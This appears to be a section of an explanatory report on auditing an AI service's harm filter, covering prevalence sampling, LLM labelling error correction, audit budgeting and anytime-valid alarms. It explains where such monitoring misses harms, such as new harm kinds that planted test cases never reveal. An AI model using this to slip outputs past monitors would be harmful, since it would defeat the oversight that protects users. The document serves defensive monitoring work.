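*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system in use at Pinterest. Every day, the system samples posts with a probability that increases with their views and risk score, then weights the results to estimate the share of views that went to posts that break a policy. A small constant added to the score gives every post with views some chance of selection, and new posts without a score are assigned a typical score. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

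When the team made a simulated risk score much less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the margin of error grew by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the margin. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged. Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting these reports is a poor substitute for audits.

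A language model labels the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. When violations are rare, however, many of its flags are false alarms, as with the fast check. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports are false. Among the invented service's released outputs, where harm is five times rarer, about five in six would be false. If the team knows the labeller's false alarm rate *f* and the share *r* of harms it recognises, it can correct the estimate:

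true harm rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

But a small error in *f* can cause a large error in the corrected rate. If *r* were 90% and the team believed *f* was 0.1% when it was 0.11%, the corrected rate for the invented service would be 55% too high.

It is safer to have people confirm whatever the model flags. A model that audited 1,000 released outputs an hour with these error rates would flag about one harmless output an hour and find a real harm every 5 or 6 hours. The model might still overlook the same harms as the fast check, so people should also audit some of the outputs it passes.

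Meta measures the same share of views on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), it often finds too few examples of the rarest violations to give a precise estimate, so it publishes only an upper limit. Two people may label the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. An AI service could do this for every suspected harm its audits find, because each one greatly affects the estimate.

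### How much review time to reserve

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar choice. It audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, and audits about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past returns to test whether one set of 600 audits a year could do both.

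| How the audits are chosen | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By risk, with inverse-probability weights | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Selecting a tenth of the audits at random removed most of the error, and the loss in recovered tax was within the margin of uncertainty. Weighting removed nearly all the error on average, but any single estimate could be far off. Setting a minimum sampling rate for every risk group reduced this spread but recovered slightly less tax.

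Before copying the 10% figure, a safety team should check what the resulting audits would find. Nearly half of the random tax audits led to a correction of at least $200, so 60 of them would yield nearly 30 such corrections. At the invented service, 60 random audits would have about a 1% chance of finding any harm. The team should instead base its number of audits on how quickly it needs to notice a problem. If missed harms rose tenfold, to 20 an hour, 10 uniform audits an hour would take about 50 hours on average to find one. If that is too slow, the service needs more audits or better targeted ones.

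Ten audits an hour take 20 minutes of reviewer time, a tenth of what escalated outputs take. Lykouris and Weng argue that setting aside a fixed part of the team for labelling wastes capacity, because it can't adjust when traffic changes. Their own learning rule, described with the review queue, gives priority to one unclear case at a time. Four reviewers have about 40 spare minutes an hour, and audits of released outputs have no deadline, so reviewers can do them in quiet periods. The service should still draw the sample evenly through the day and keep each selected output until someone reviews it. Otherwise the audits will mostly cover outputs from quiet hours.

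If reviewers have no spare time, each audit leaves one escalated output unreviewed. Dropping 10 escalations an hour that are as likely to be harmful as the average one would let through 0.72 more harms an hour, or about 360 by the time uniform audits find one. Dropping the ten lowest-scoring escalations would probably let through fewer harms, but still many. The audits are worth this only if the team uses what it finds, for instance by retraining the fast check on a kind of harm it had been missing.

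### An alarm that stays valid under constant checking

Teams want to check audit results as they come in, but ordinary statistical tests assume a single look at a time fixed in advance. If a team tests each week's audits at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals also generally fail when earlier results influence what the team audits next or when it stops. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often the team checks the results.

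Dubey and Huo (2026) describe one in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each audit that harms exceed an allowed rate *b*. After each audit,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(*H* − *b*)]

where *H* is 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if not. Here λ is the size of the bet, which the team must fix before seeing the output. If the harm rate is at most *b*, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every audit and raise an alarm at 20.

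Suppose the invented service allows 2 harms in 9,900 released outputs and sets λ to 9. Each harm found multiplies the wealth by about 10, and each harmless output reduces it by 0.18%. Two harms within about 880 audits would raise the alarm. If the harm rate rose tenfold, 10 uniform audits an hour would typically detect it in 4 or 5 days. If it only doubled, detection would take about 160 days, even with a bet chosen to suit a doubling. No bet can avoid this delay, because the audits so rarely find a harm. Auditing 10 outputs an hour near the threshold would detect a doubling there in about 16 days, but would not detect harms elsewhere.

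An alarm doesn't show whether the fast check has started missing a larger share of harms or users are making more harmful requests while the miss rate stays the same.

Dubey and Huo tested their method on a question-answering system, where a "miss" was a set of suggested answers that left out the correct one. When the questions changed so that misses exceeded the allowed rate, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs, and it stayed silent in all 222 runs with no such increase. Small increases were harder to detect. In simulations with an allowed miss rate of 10%, the alarm went off in 60% of runs when the true rate was 12.3% and in about 99% when it was 14.6% or more. Thousands of labels were enough because misses are far more common in these tests than harms are in the invented service.

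The method also works when only one query in ten has a label, provided the choice of which queries to label doesn't depend on the outcome, as in random audits. The team can replace the model without restarting the test if it calibrates each new version on fresh data and allows for the chance that a calibration is wrong. In simulations with a new version every 100 queries, a test that carried its wealth over between versions detected 99.9% of increases of 4 percentage points, while tests that restarted with each version detected at most 4.5%.

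Auditors can also search for the kinds of output where a system fails. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that remain valid as this search proceeds. The tests cover only kinds of output that make up at least a chosen share of traffic. In the invented service, 10 random audits an hour would include a kind of output that appears once an hour only about once in 1,000 hours.

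### Planting known harms

The team can get faster results by sending known harmful examples through the fast check, with a safeguard that prevents them from taking effect. A hundred examples take minutes to run and would reveal if a software update had broken the classifier. Cases planted in the review queue test the reviewers instead.

Planted examples only show how well the check handles harms the team already knows about. Suppose 8 of the service's 10 hourly harms are of familiar kinds, all of which the fast check flags, and the other 2 are of a new kind that it never flags. The check would flag every planted example, so the measured miss rate would be 0% instead of the true 20%. Pinterest avoids a similar error by drawing the cases that test its labelling model from the same random sample as its daily audits, because a conveniently chosen set can misstate error rates. When an audit uncovers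 a new kind of harm, the team can add versions of it to the planted set and will then see within minutes if the check later misses them.
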